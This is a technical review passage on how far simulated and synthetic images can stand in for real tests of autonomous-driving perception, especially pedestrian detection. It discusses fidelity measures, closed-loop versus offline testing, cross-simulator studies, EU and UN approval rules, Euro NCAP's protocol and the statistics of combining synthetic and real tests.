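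A comparison of outputs should include false detections as well as missed people. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes a roadside lidar detector trained on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real place. On one set of real recordings, two thirds of its confident pedestrian detections were on street clutter missing from the twin. A tester who checked only the labelled pedestrians would not have noticed these false detections.

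### Counting only the disagreements that matter for safety

Requiring the same output for every object is stricter than a safety test needs. If a car is driving slowly and the renderer draws a blurred figure 200 metres away, it hardly matters whether the detector finds that figure. Cheng and colleagues therefore define safety-aware fidelity, a looser form of output agreement. Let s be a function that keeps only the parts of the output that could affect safety. A synthetic image then has safety-aware fidelity if

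s(f(xₛ)) = s(f(xᵣ))

Their example has one car close ahead and another far away. The detector misses both cars in the real image but only the distant one in the synthetic image. The synthetic image fails the test because it hides the dangerous miss of the near car. If the detector had missed the near car in both images, the synthetic image would have passed, because the definition rates an image on whether it reproduces the detector's dangerous mistakes, not on how well the detector performs.

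To test this, the researchers took 90 photographs from KITTI, the collection of German street recordings behind Virtual KITTI, and made three synthetic versions of each. One version imitated the look of the simulator CARLA. A diffusion model redrew the scene for the other two, using its outlines for one and a depth map for the other. The researchers ran three standard detectors on all the images and treated an object as relevant to safety if it was large enough in the image. Then they counted the relevant objects that a detector found in one version but not in the other.

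They also calibrated the images, trying 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness to find the one with the fewest disagreements. With the SSD detector, the CARLA-style images produced 105 disagreements at the best setting and 130 at the worst. Across all nine pairings of detector and image type, the best setting had 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. The best setting differed between detectors, and in six of the nine pairings it also differed from the setting that gave the best agreement over all objects.

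Cheng and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the gains are modest. They measured the gains on the same 90 images they had used to choose the settings, and relative to the worst setting rather than the unadjusted images. How the images were made mattered more than the settings did. For the detector FCOS, even the best settings left 105 disagreements on the CARLA-style images and 230 on those drawn from depth maps.

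The count also gives equal weight to false alarms, where the detector misses an object only in the synthetic image, and hidden dangers, where it misses one only in the photograph. Cheng and colleagues want a clean synthetic test to be strong evidence of safe behaviour in reality, which requires hidden dangers to have their own count and limit.

A further experiment showed how much the method depends on exact pairs. The researchers had ChatGPT describe each photograph and DALL·E 3 draw a new image from the description. They could not control how many cars appeared or where, so they could not match objects one by one. Instead, they compared miss rates averaged over nearby objects.

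### Comparing what happens inside the network

Two outputs can agree although the network arrived at them differently. One way to check is to compare the features that the network computes in its intermediate layers. If fₗ stands for the features in layer l, Cheng and colleagues require that

D(fₗ(xₛ), fₗ(xᵣ)) ≤ ε for every chosen layer l

A safety case can formally require a comparison of the detector's internal features on the real and rendered scenes. Similar features do not guarantee the same output, because later layers can amplify a small difference. The comparison also counts every feature equally, including the many that have no influence on the result. For example, the network may respond differently to a rendered sky without this affecting whether it detects the pedestrian.

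### Finding the evidence that decides the output

*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing only the parts of the image that decide the output. In its hypothetical example, a system steers 20 degrees to the left in both the real and synthetic versions of a scene. It does so in the real image because it has detected a pedestrian ahead, but in the synthetic one it has overlooked a dog and is reacting to a road sign. The outputs match, yet the synthetic test provides no evidence that the system responds to pedestrians.

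They call their measure decisive-feature fidelity (DFF). Despite the name it is a distance, so a lower value means closer agreement. In the most recent version, which Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, describe, the calculation starts with a single image x and a fixed model:

1. Summarize the model's output as one number, s(x), such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel belongs to the drivable road.
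2. Set a target that differs from this number by 0.1.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to bring the output to the target while changing the image as little as possible.
4. From all the versions that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, keep the one with the smallest change.
5. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels. This is the evidence map, M(x).

In the third step, the program looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

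(s(x′) − target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

The first term is small when the output is near the target, and the second is small when the image has changed little. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the third term discourages speckled changes. The weights w and λ set the balance between the three terms. If the program can shift the steering value with the smallest penalty by altering the lane markings, the map will be bright there.

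To compare a photograph with its synthetic counterpart, the researchers average each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculate

DFF = average over all cells of (M(xₛ) − M(xᵣ))²

Suppose a grid has only four cells. If the map is (0.04, 0, 0, 0) for the photograph and (0, 0, 0, 0.04) for the rendering, the evidence has moved from one corner to another and the DFF is 0.0008. If the rendering's map is instead (0.08, 0, 0, 0), the evidence is in the same place but the program needed a larger change, and the DFF is 0.0004. The DFF therefore mixes changes in the evidence's location with changes in its strength.

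A single distance does not tell an engineer what to fix. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, therefore assign the evidence to 19 scene concepts, such as road, building, sky and person. A separate segmentation network labels the cells, and for each concept k the researchers calculate

cₖ = evidence in the cells labelled k ÷ number of those cells

The concept version of DFF is the average squared difference in cₖ over the 19 concepts. Subtracting the real cₖ from the synthetic one shows the direction of each change. For instance, a steering model depended more on terrain, walls and sky in Virtual KITTI 2 than in the matching photographs, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. The makers of a simulator could use these differences to decide what to work on first.

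However, these shifts are less certain than they look. In a check of 50 synthetic images, the median search for the steering model ended 0.40 from its target, while the researchers considered 0.08 close enough. At least half of those maps therefore come from searches that did not reach the intended output. The searches for the other two models came much closer.

### Ten image generators and three driving models

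*Mechanism Parity* tests both versions of the measure in a larger experiment. The researchers trained ten diffusion models to turn the labels of a Virtual KITTI 2 scene into an image. They trained one only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI 2 picture. They trained the other nine to also agree with the photograph in outputs (three models), evidence maps (three) or concepts (three).

The main test used 96 KITTI photographs from three drives, each with ten generated counterparts, and a further test used 60 photographs from two other drives. The models under test predicted a steering value, the drivable area and the lane lines. All three stayed fixed throughout. These are the main results, with the last column taken from the further test:

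| Model | Average output agreement (1 = identical) | Correlation of output agreement with DFF | Correlation of DFF with a second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

The correlations in the middle column are weak, and the one for steering is positive. If matching outputs went together with matching evidence, all three would be strongly negative. On the two other drives, all three were close to zero. DFF also correlated only weakly with differences in the networks' internal features (at most 0.20 in either direction) and with LPIPS (at most 0.22). Safaei and colleagues conclude that "output similarity is not enough".

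The low values in the first column weaken that conclusion. For drivable area, the two outputs overlapped by 45% on average, whereas *Quantifying Fidelity* counted outputs as agreeing only if they overlapped by at least 70%. In most of these pairs the outputs differ, so they are not cases of the right output for the wrong reason. Even the study's example of a convincing lane-line image has an output agreement of only 0.20. The evidence might match much better among pairs whose outputs agree, but a correlation over all pairs would barely show it.

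The comparison with appearance has a similar weakness, because the researchers measured how closely each generated image resembled the Virtual KITTI 2 picture but compared its evidence map with that of the photograph. An image can match the rendering exactly and still look different from the photograph. The weak correlation with LPIPS therefore doesn't contradict Lindström and colleagues, who compared their renderings with the photographs.

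The researchers also counted the cases that worried them most, in which an image ranked high for appearance and output agreement but its evidence differed a lot from the photograph's. They found 426 such cases among 2,880 evaluations, or 14.8%, which is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

### A planted shortcut

A weak correlation could also mean that DFF measures nothing of interest. To rule this out, Safaei and colleagues built a model that they knew predicted steering correctly from an irrelevant cue. They put a small patch in the corner of the training images and retrained a copy of the steering model to read the steering value from the patch's brightness and ignore the road. They trained a second copy with the same patches but made the brightness uninformative, so it had to keep using the road.

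In a test on 60 new images, the patch encoded the original model's own prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, with a score of 0.66, so the difference between them did not show in their outputs, but it did show in their evidence maps. For the copy that read the patch, the patch held 3.5 times as much evidence as expected for its area, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. The DFF between the original and the patch-reading copy was about twice that between the original and the other copy.

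This is the best evidence in the study that the method can detect a wrong reason. However, it compares different models on the same image, while a tester wants to compare one model on two images. When the researchers instead planted a misleading cue in the synthetic images, they got no significant response. They may be right to blame their simplified method of planting it, but the study still lacks the control that a tester most needs. They also could not build a comparable check for the drivable-area and lane-line models.

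### Calibration that brought no advantage

If DFF measures something that matters, training an image generator to reduce it should produce better test images. *Quantifying Fidelity* reported this kind of success. In one example, calibrating an image only for output agreement cut the output error for drivable area by 74% but increased DFF by 16%. Including DFF in the calibration gave the same output error with a smaller increase in DFF. Averaged over the test images, including it lowered DFF for all three models.

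The later study did not reproduce the improvement. None of the nine generators with an additional aim had a significantly lower DFF than the plain one, for any of the three models. The three generators tuned for the steering model also produced visibly broken images. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the methods differed, since the earlier study adjusted a few of a generator's settings while the later one retrained it. Safaei and colleagues report the failure and do not claim to know its cause. For now, engineers have no good reason to expect that tuning a generator for DFF will improve its images for testing.

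### How far to trust an evidence map

The evidence maps are approximate. Repeating the search from slightly different starting points gave similar maps, but a second common method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, agreed well with the search only for drivable area. For steering and lane lines the correlations were 0.13 and 0.11, so the two methods ranked the images almost independently. A high DFF for a single steering or lane-line image may therefore reflect the method more than the model.

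Some of the map also comes from the image alone. After the researchers replaced all the steering model's learned weights with random ones, its maps still had a correlation of 0.56 with the original maps.

None of these studies tested a pedestrian detector, and going from lane lines to people is a large step. Roads and lanes fill much of the picture, while a pedestrian may be tiny. In a KITTI image of 1,248 by 376 pixels, each cell of the 16-by-16 grid is 78 pixels wide and about 24 high. A person 20 pixels wide and 50 high would share at least three cells with whatever is beside them, so the map could not show whether the detector was using the person's legs or a parked car next to them. Safaei and colleagues advise caution about small concepts such as people and traffic lights. A tester would need a finer grid, and a separate map for each person because a detector produces a separate result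 for each one.

### Where paired scenes run out

Each of these comparisons needs a real recording. Larger collections of paired real and rendered scenes are becoming available, and they include pedestrians. For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded an 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night, and built a virtual copy of it in CARLA. Their program can place every labelled road user, including several hundred pedestrians, at the recorded position. So far they have tested detectors only on the real recordings. The virtual road users are stand-in models from the simulator's library, so a rendered pedestrian will match the real one in position but not in appearance or clothing.

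A virtual copy of a district also covers only that district. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) uses recordings from several South Korean cities, but only those made inside two mapped areas have virtual counterparts. The system can generate other street scenes, but they have no matching recordings.

The most important limitation of DFF is that nobody has recorded the dangerous scenes that testers want to simulate. *Quantifying Fidelity* recommends DFF mainly for copies of real scenes. If the tester has moved a pedestrian into the road or added fog, there is no photograph to match, and the detector's evidence should change anyway. DFF can then check only that the evidence stays stable, or within an expected range, as the tester varies the scene.

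### Whether matching outputs are enough

A car brakes in response to its detector's output, however the detector arrived at it. If a tester has paired real and rendered scenes for all the conditions in a safety claim, and the detector finds and misses the same people in both versions, then the renderings predict its behaviour well in those conditions, even if the evidence maps differ. That difference might not be a fault, since a detector can correctly recognize someone by their legs in one image and by their head and shoulders in another.

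The reasons for a detector's outputs start to matter when the tester goes beyond the recorded scenes. Suppose a renderer gives every person a slightly too sharp outline, and the detector relies on this outline in renderings but on subtler cues in photographs. On clear days it finds everyone in both, so the outputs agree. When the tester adds simulated fog, the outlines remain visible and the detector still finds everyone, but in real fog it misses people. Comparing outputs on clear days would not reveal this problem, but comparing the cues the detector relies on might.

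If the pairs of real and rendered scenes cover the conditions in a safety claim, matching outputs are therefore enough to support it. A claim that extends to other conditions also needs a reason to believe that the same cues will keep working there. Evidence maps could in principle supply that reason, but they are still too unreliable. It would be more convincing to film a few scenes in real fog, render copies of them and compare the outputs again, which would also test the simulated fog.

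Safaei and colleagues likewise argue that a mismatch in evidence can justify rejecting a simulated test or examining it first, whereas a match removes only one concern and does not show that the system is safe. Rejecting a test because of a mismatch also seems premature, given how little the two methods agree on steering and lane lines. It would be better to treat the mismatch as a reason to look at the images. The researchers have not tested whether pairs with matching outputs but different evidence are more likely to disagree once the weather or the light changes. Testers would need to compare evidence only if such pairs are more likely to disagree, because the comparison would then warn them of failures that comparing outputs misses.

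## When a simulated scene can stand in for a physical test

A test on single images, even perfectly paired ones, cannot show whether a car stops in time. When a detector controls the brakes, each detection changes the car's speed and therefore the next image. Engineers call a test "closed-loop" if it includes this feedback and "offline" if it uses a fixed set of images.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a person standing 14 metres ahead. Its camera records ten images a second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If the detector finds the person in the first image, the car stops after about 12 metres. If it misses the person in the first three images, the car travels another 4 metres before braking and hits the person at about 21 km/h. If it finds the person in the first image but misses three later ones, a system that keeps braking after one detection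 still stops in time. An offline test would count three misses in both cases. SMIRK's braking tests included the effect of detections on the car's motion, but its miss rates did not.

### Small steering errors that add up

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often offline and closed-loop tests disagree. They used three publicly available networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which were trained on recordings of a human driver to predict a steering angle from camera images.

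Both kinds of test ran in the simulator PreScan, so the researchers first checked whether its images were a reasonable substitute for photographs. They generated 100 drives and matched 92 of them to stretches of a real recording with similar steering. The networks' average errors on the real and simulated versions differed by less than 2.5° in 96% of pairs for Autumn, 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. The researchers' conclusion that simulated images are a reliable alternative is too generous, because the networks' average errors on the full set of real test images were only 0.9° to 1.4°, and a difference of 2.5° could more than double them. For Chauffeur, the average difference between the two versions (2.0°) was larger than its average error on the real images (1.4°).

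For the main comparison, the researchers generated 90 drives that together cover every pair of values for 32 attributes of the road, car, weather and surroundings. In the offline test, the network processed images from a car that followed the road correctly, and passed if its average error was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

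| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two verdicts differed in 152 of the 270 cases, and the offline test gave the more favourable verdict in 150 of them. Once it was steering, each network failed between 75% and 80% of the drives it had passed offline.

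In one drive, the network's error never reached 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Errors to the same side push the car further and further out, while errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel, and the average error can be identical in both cases. As the car drifts, its camera also records the road from positions that the offline images do not include.

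How often the verdicts disagree depends partly on the 2.5° limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it because a car that is 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds. But that calculation treats a steering error as a fixed error in direction. If the front wheels stay turned 2.5° too far, the car keeps curving, and an ordinary car would be roughly four metres off after the same time. A stricter offline limit would therefore be fairer and would remove some of the disagreements, but probably not most of them, since the researchers report that many remain when they halve the limit. The correlation between the average steering error and the car's distance from the lane centre, which does not depend on any limit, was also below 0.5 for all three networks.

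The researchers then looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the offline test alone would be enough. After more than 700 drives and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that predicted with more than 71% accuracy whether the two tests would agree.

These percentages do not apply to pedestrian detectors. A lane-keeping network steers continuously, so its errors can add up, whereas an emergency-braking system makes one main decision. An offline test of a pedestrian detector could easily be too pessimistic, because missing a person in one image does little harm if the detector finds them in the next. Only a test that runs the detector together with the brakes can show whether the offline result is too pessimistic.

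### One warning system in two simulators

A closed-loop test also depends on how the simulator models the movement of cars and people. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran the pedestrian-detection system PeVi in both PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, the simulator that SMIRK runs in. PeVi warns the driver about a pedestrian in a zone ahead of the car but does not brake.

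The researchers kept the scene as simple as they could, with a straight road, no buildings, no shadows and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find dangerous combinations. Forty 150-minute searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all of them collisions or near misses, in which the car and the pedestrian came within a metre or half a second of each other. The researchers counted a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They found 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, so the two simulators seem to agree, judging by these totals.

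The researchers then ran every scenario in the other simulator:

| Result in the first simulator | Scenarios | Near miss or collision, pedestrian missed | Near miss or collision, pedestrian detected | No longer a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan, pedestrian missed | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| PreScan, pedestrian detected | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Pro-SiVIC, pedestrian missed | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
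| Pro-SiVIC, pedestrian detected | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

When scenarios were repeated across two simulators, 34% of the violations from PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those from Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Of the 400 scenarios from PreScan, 189 produced a violation in one simulator but not the other. In 106 of these, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, so the difference was in how they moved. In the other 83, PeVi detected the pedestrian in one simulator and missed them in the other.

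The experiment cannot show what caused those 83 differences. PreScan's pedestrian is a man who swings his arms normally, and Pro-SiVIC's is a woman in different clothes who pumps her arms like a sprinter. The simulators also have different built-in sensor models. PeVi also lost about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, although the researchers reduced this problem by repeating each scenario 20 times.

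In both simulators, PeVi failed in every scenario in which the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more. In Pro-SiVIC, it also failed often between 54 and 61 km/h, a pattern that did not appear in PreScan. An engineer using only Pro-SiVIC might have spent weeks on this medium-speed weakness without knowing that it was absent in another simulator.

Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this advice for lane keeping. Combining two general-purpose simulators predicted a driving network's failures better than either one alone. However, the study checked those predictions against a digital twin of a car, which is itself a simulation. Disagreement between simulators is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence about a real street because both simulators can share the same flaw.

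### A model car on a real track

The most direct check is to repeat the simulated drive with a physical car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this indoors with a small model car that had a camera and a depth sensor. They compared four set-ups:

- Simulation: the car, track, obstacles and sensor data are all virtual.
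- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a real car drives on the track, but its software receives only simulated sensor data.
- Mixed reality: a real car uses its own sensors, and a program draws virtual obstacles into their data.
- Physical test: the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a network that steers directly from camera images and had learned from 50 real laps. The other grouped the depth sensor's measurements into obstacles and planned a path around them, without a learned detector. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. These are the numbers of failed runs:

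| System and course | Physical test | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
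| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The simulation underestimated the camera network's performance on the hard course and overestimated it in the unfamiliar room, so no single correction could fix both results. It probably overestimated performance in the room because the simulated version lacked the visual clutter that caused the network to make errors in the real one. On the hard course, the network also failed when a real car was moving but the images were simulated, so the images must have caused the underestimate.

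With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were 45% tighter. A further experiment with the depth-sensor system showed that these errors mattered less than the sensor data. When the researchers gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, all eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs on the hard course succeeded. The four earlier physical failures had therefore come from detecting the obstacles too late or wrongly, and the simulated depth sensor was too clean to reproduce them.

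There were few runs. The difference between five failures and none on the hard course is hard to attribute to chance. Four failures in eight physical runs against none in eight simulated ones is less conclusive, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 13 if both set-ups had the same true failure rate. Mixed reality matched the physical test on every course, which is encouraging, but four failures in eight runs are compatible with any failure rate from about 16% to 84%.

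Mixed reality is also less promising for pedestrians than these results suggest. The floor, walls and lane markings in the images were real, and only the obstacles were rendered. In a pedestrian test, the person would be rendered, and it is uncertain whether a detector responds to a rendered person as it would to a real one. On a scale of similarity to real images, where 1 means identical, mixed reality scored 0.93 and full simulation scored 0.21. But most of each mixed image comes from the real camera, so a badly rendered obstacle would hardly lower the score.

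Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not of the same size. Their own simulator was not photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger.

### What researchers compare when they study the gap

Few experiments follow a difference from the sensor to the outcome of the drive, as this one does. In their October 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies of the simulation-to-reality gap from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap and 132 (56%) measure it, including 76 that do both. Of the 103 that only try to reduce it, 15 do not substantively evaluate whether the attempt worked. Only three of the 235 studies tested systems built specifically to detect pedestrians or cyclists, although others tested general object detectors.

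The survey sorts the main measurements into four groups: sensor data and perception (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), the vehicle's physical motion (37), and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies use measurements from at least two groups, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

A flaw in an image affects the verdict only if it changes what the detector reports, that report changes the braking, and the braking determines whether the car hits someone. A study that measures only images therefore cannot show whether improving them affects safety, and a study that counts only collisions can show that the simulator is wrong but not why. A study can use several families of measures without connecting them, and the survey could not determine how many studies make the connection.

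Many experiments combine simulation with something real, but the real part supports only claims about that part, and only in the conditions that the researchers compared. A recorded street scene contains real images, but the recording continues as filmed even if the system under test would have braked. A physical car on a test rig has real brakes, but it may be responding to a rendered pedestrian. Developers may build a virtual street from measurements of a real one, but they cannot also use those measurements as an independent test of the simulation.

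Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of verdicts, as in the table from Ul Haq and colleagues. They also want separate results for scenarios close to the pass limit. A simulator that makes the detector respond 0.3 seconds too early turns a collision into a safe stop when the pedestrian is 14 metres ahead, but does not change the outcome at 40 metres. A high overall agreement rate may therefore mean only that most of the scenarios were easy.

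### How EU approval rules assess a simulation

Approval authorities have to decide whether to accept simulated results from a manufacturer that cannot test everything physically. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III concerns the credibility of a virtual toolchain, meaning all the models and software behind a simulated test. Credibility in this sense covers the people and processes behind the toolchain as well as its accuracy. The assessment has five main parts:

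1. Management: the manufacturer documents who runs the toolchain, what experience they have, which software versions they use and where the input data came from.
2. Description: it states what the toolchain is for, what it assumes, where its limits and uncertainties lie, and how much harm an error in it could cause.
3. Verification: it checks the program for coding and numerical errors, and measures how strongly the results depend on each input.
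4. Validation: it compares simulated results with physical ones, using stated scenarios, measures and accuracy requirements, and estimates the remaining uncertainty.
5. Independent assessment: the authority or its technical service audits the documents and can ask for further tests.

Verification can confirm that a simulator calculates its fog formula correctly, but only validation can show whether a pedestrian detector responds to the simulated fog as it does to real fog. The manufacturer can validate the camera model alone, the camera model together with the virtual surroundings, or the complete system. Finding that the camera model is accurate does not show that the detector responds to a rendered person as it does to a real one.

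To cover learned perception, the manufacturer would have to measure the detector's own output. It could, for example, compare the distance at which the detector first detects a pedestrian in simulated runs with the distance in matching runs on a test track. Part 4 does not prescribe this measure or a numerical tolerance for it. The manufacturer proposes both, and the assessor has to judge whether they are good enough. A single tolerance for all scenarios would be hard to justify, because a four-metre difference is harmless in some and changes the outcome in others.

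The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on this assessment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 rules in March 2026 but left Part 4 unchanged. It mainly added requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, including direct tests of detection. The tester places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car must stop for it.

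The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. A manufacturer whose system misses crouching children could therefore specify something larger, and the listed tests might not reveal the problem. The car would still have to meet a separate requirement to avoid all collisions with road users in its path. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios, so finding the problem depends largely on whether it questions the manufacturer's choice.

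### What the new UN rules add

The EU's assessment closely follows UN guidelines on testing automated driving. As Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and call for manufacturers to justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios they compared. Extrapolation is the hardest part for pedestrian detection. A manufacturer can compare a simulated dummy with a physical one on a track, but it wants to draw conclusions about a child running out between parked cars.

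*ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) records a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines into regulatory provisions on virtual testing. According to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026), the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted new rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, described in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

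Manufacturers must now show that their virtual test environments meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). The strictness is probably in the documentation and audits more than in fixed limits. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the co-chair of the UN working group, presenting the drafts in March 2026, said they rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

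This approach has an advantage for learned perception, because no regulator could write a pass limit that suits every detector, camera and street. But it makes the assessor's job difficult. An assessor who is not an expert in neural networks may accept a camera model because its images look right, although the experiments with paired scenes show that this is weak evidence for the model's validity.

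GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late proposal, dated 10 June, to change the global technical regulation so that manufacturers must document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For SMIRK's simulator, a complete list of limitations would include the lack of girl pedestrians and the identical radar signatures. An assessor could then ask for physical tests of these cases.

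The UN forum is also considering virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in its other vehicle regulations. After the June session, GlobalAutoRegs listed credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved points. A safety margin would matter if a simulator tends to make pedestrians too easy to detect, because a car that barely stops in time in that simulator should not pass. The forum expects a separate reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

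### Euro NCAP leaves detection out of the simulation

Euro NCAP, whose safety ratings are voluntary, uses simulation for a narrower purpose. The March 2025 version of its virtual-testing protocol lets manufacturers use simulated tests to predict how a car will perform in Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance tests (Euro NCAP, 2025). The protocol covers scenarios where a pedestrian crosses the car's path. The manufacturer checks its own simulation model against set criteria and submits a dossier, and physical tests then verify part of the result.

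The protocol allows simulations with what it calls perfect perception. The braking software receives every object with 100% certainty from the moment the physical sensors would have classified it within an idealised field of view. The detector is not part of the simulation, so the test does not depend on how realistic the rendered images are. It covers only how the car responds once the braking software has the pedestrian's position.

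This is a sensible way to use a simulator, because the movement of a braking car is much easier to model than a neural network's response to a rendered coat. But such a simulation leaves out detection errors, which caused all four of the depth-sensor system's failures in the physical tests of the model car. A manufacturer that assumed perfect perception would have predicted no failures.

Only the physical tests can therefore reveal detection failures, and these tests use standard dummies. When a car brakes for the dummy, it shows that it can detect the dummy under the test conditions. This is some evidence that it would detect a similar person on a similar road, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a kneeling child or a construction worker in protective clothing.

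## How many real tests a large synthetic test can replace

A manufacturer that wants to use simulated results as evidence about its detector has to work out how much they add to its real tests. A million simulated encounters with pedestrians may replace thousands of real tests or none, depending on how closely the detector's misses in synthetic scenes match its misses in the corresponding real ones.

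### A million encounters without a miss

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all of N independent simulated encounters. If its miss rate in the simulator is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ N. The upper limit on the simulator miss rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3 ÷ N, or about 3 in a million after a million encounters without a miss.

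That limit applies only to the simulator. When the detector misses a real person, it either misses the synthetic copy as well or finds it, so

real miss rate ≤ synthetic miss rate + share of scenes missed only in reality

Only paired scenes can put an upper limit on the last term. Suppose the manufacturer has 300 pairs, and the detector never missed a real person after finding that person's synthetic copy. By the same rule, the share of scenes missed only in reality is below about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The two limits add up to 1.0003%.

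The million simulated encounters have contributed nothing useful. A detector with such a low synthetic miss rate almost certainly found everyone in the 300 copies, so it also found everyone in the 300 photographs. Those 300 real tests alone would have given a limit of 1%. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 pairs without a miss that occurs only in the photograph, however many synthetic scenes it adds.

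Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so their sum holds with at least 90% confidence. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves a general rule for dividing the permitted error between two such limits. Here it makes sense to give nearly all of that error to the pairs. With 0.1% for the simulation and 4.9% for the pairs, the simulated limit rises to 7 in a million, the total stays at about 1%, and the combined confidence is 95%.

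These figures assume that the 300 pairs are a random sample of encounters in the ODD, and that the million synthetic scenes have the same mix of situations as encounters there. The encounters must also be independent, and the detector must not change. SMIRK's verification images are far from independent because they share three human figures.

### Correcting a synthetic miss rate

Most detectors miss some people in both kinds of image, and then the pairs can do more than set a limit. For each scene, let r be 1 if the detector misses the person in the real image and 0 if it finds them, and let s be the same for the synthetic image. The manufacturer runs N synthetic scenes and n separate pairs, and calculates

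corrected miss rate = average of s over the N scenes + average of (r − s) over the n pairs

The second average is an estimate of the simulation-to-reality gap. Adding it removes the simulator's bias on average, however large the bias is. What remains is random error:

variance = Var(s) ÷ N + Var(r − s) ÷ n

More synthetic scenes shrink the first term, but only more pairs or better agreement within them can shrink the second.

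A test might use 2,000 pairs of real and synthetic images and 100,000 synthetic scenes, with a miss rate of 4% on real images and 3% on synthetic ones. The 2,000 real images alone would give a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0000192, and a 95% interval of 4% ± 0.86 percentage points.

Now suppose that the detector misses both versions in 2% of scenes. It then misses only the real person in another 2% and only the synthetic one in 1%. The difference r − s is therefore 1 or −1 in 3% of scenes and averages 0.01, so its variance is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299. The total variance is

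0.0291 ÷ 100,000 + 0.0299 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.0000152

and the interval narrows to ± 0.77 points. Real tests alone would need about 2,500 images for the same precision, so the 100,000 synthetic scenes have replaced about 500 real tests.

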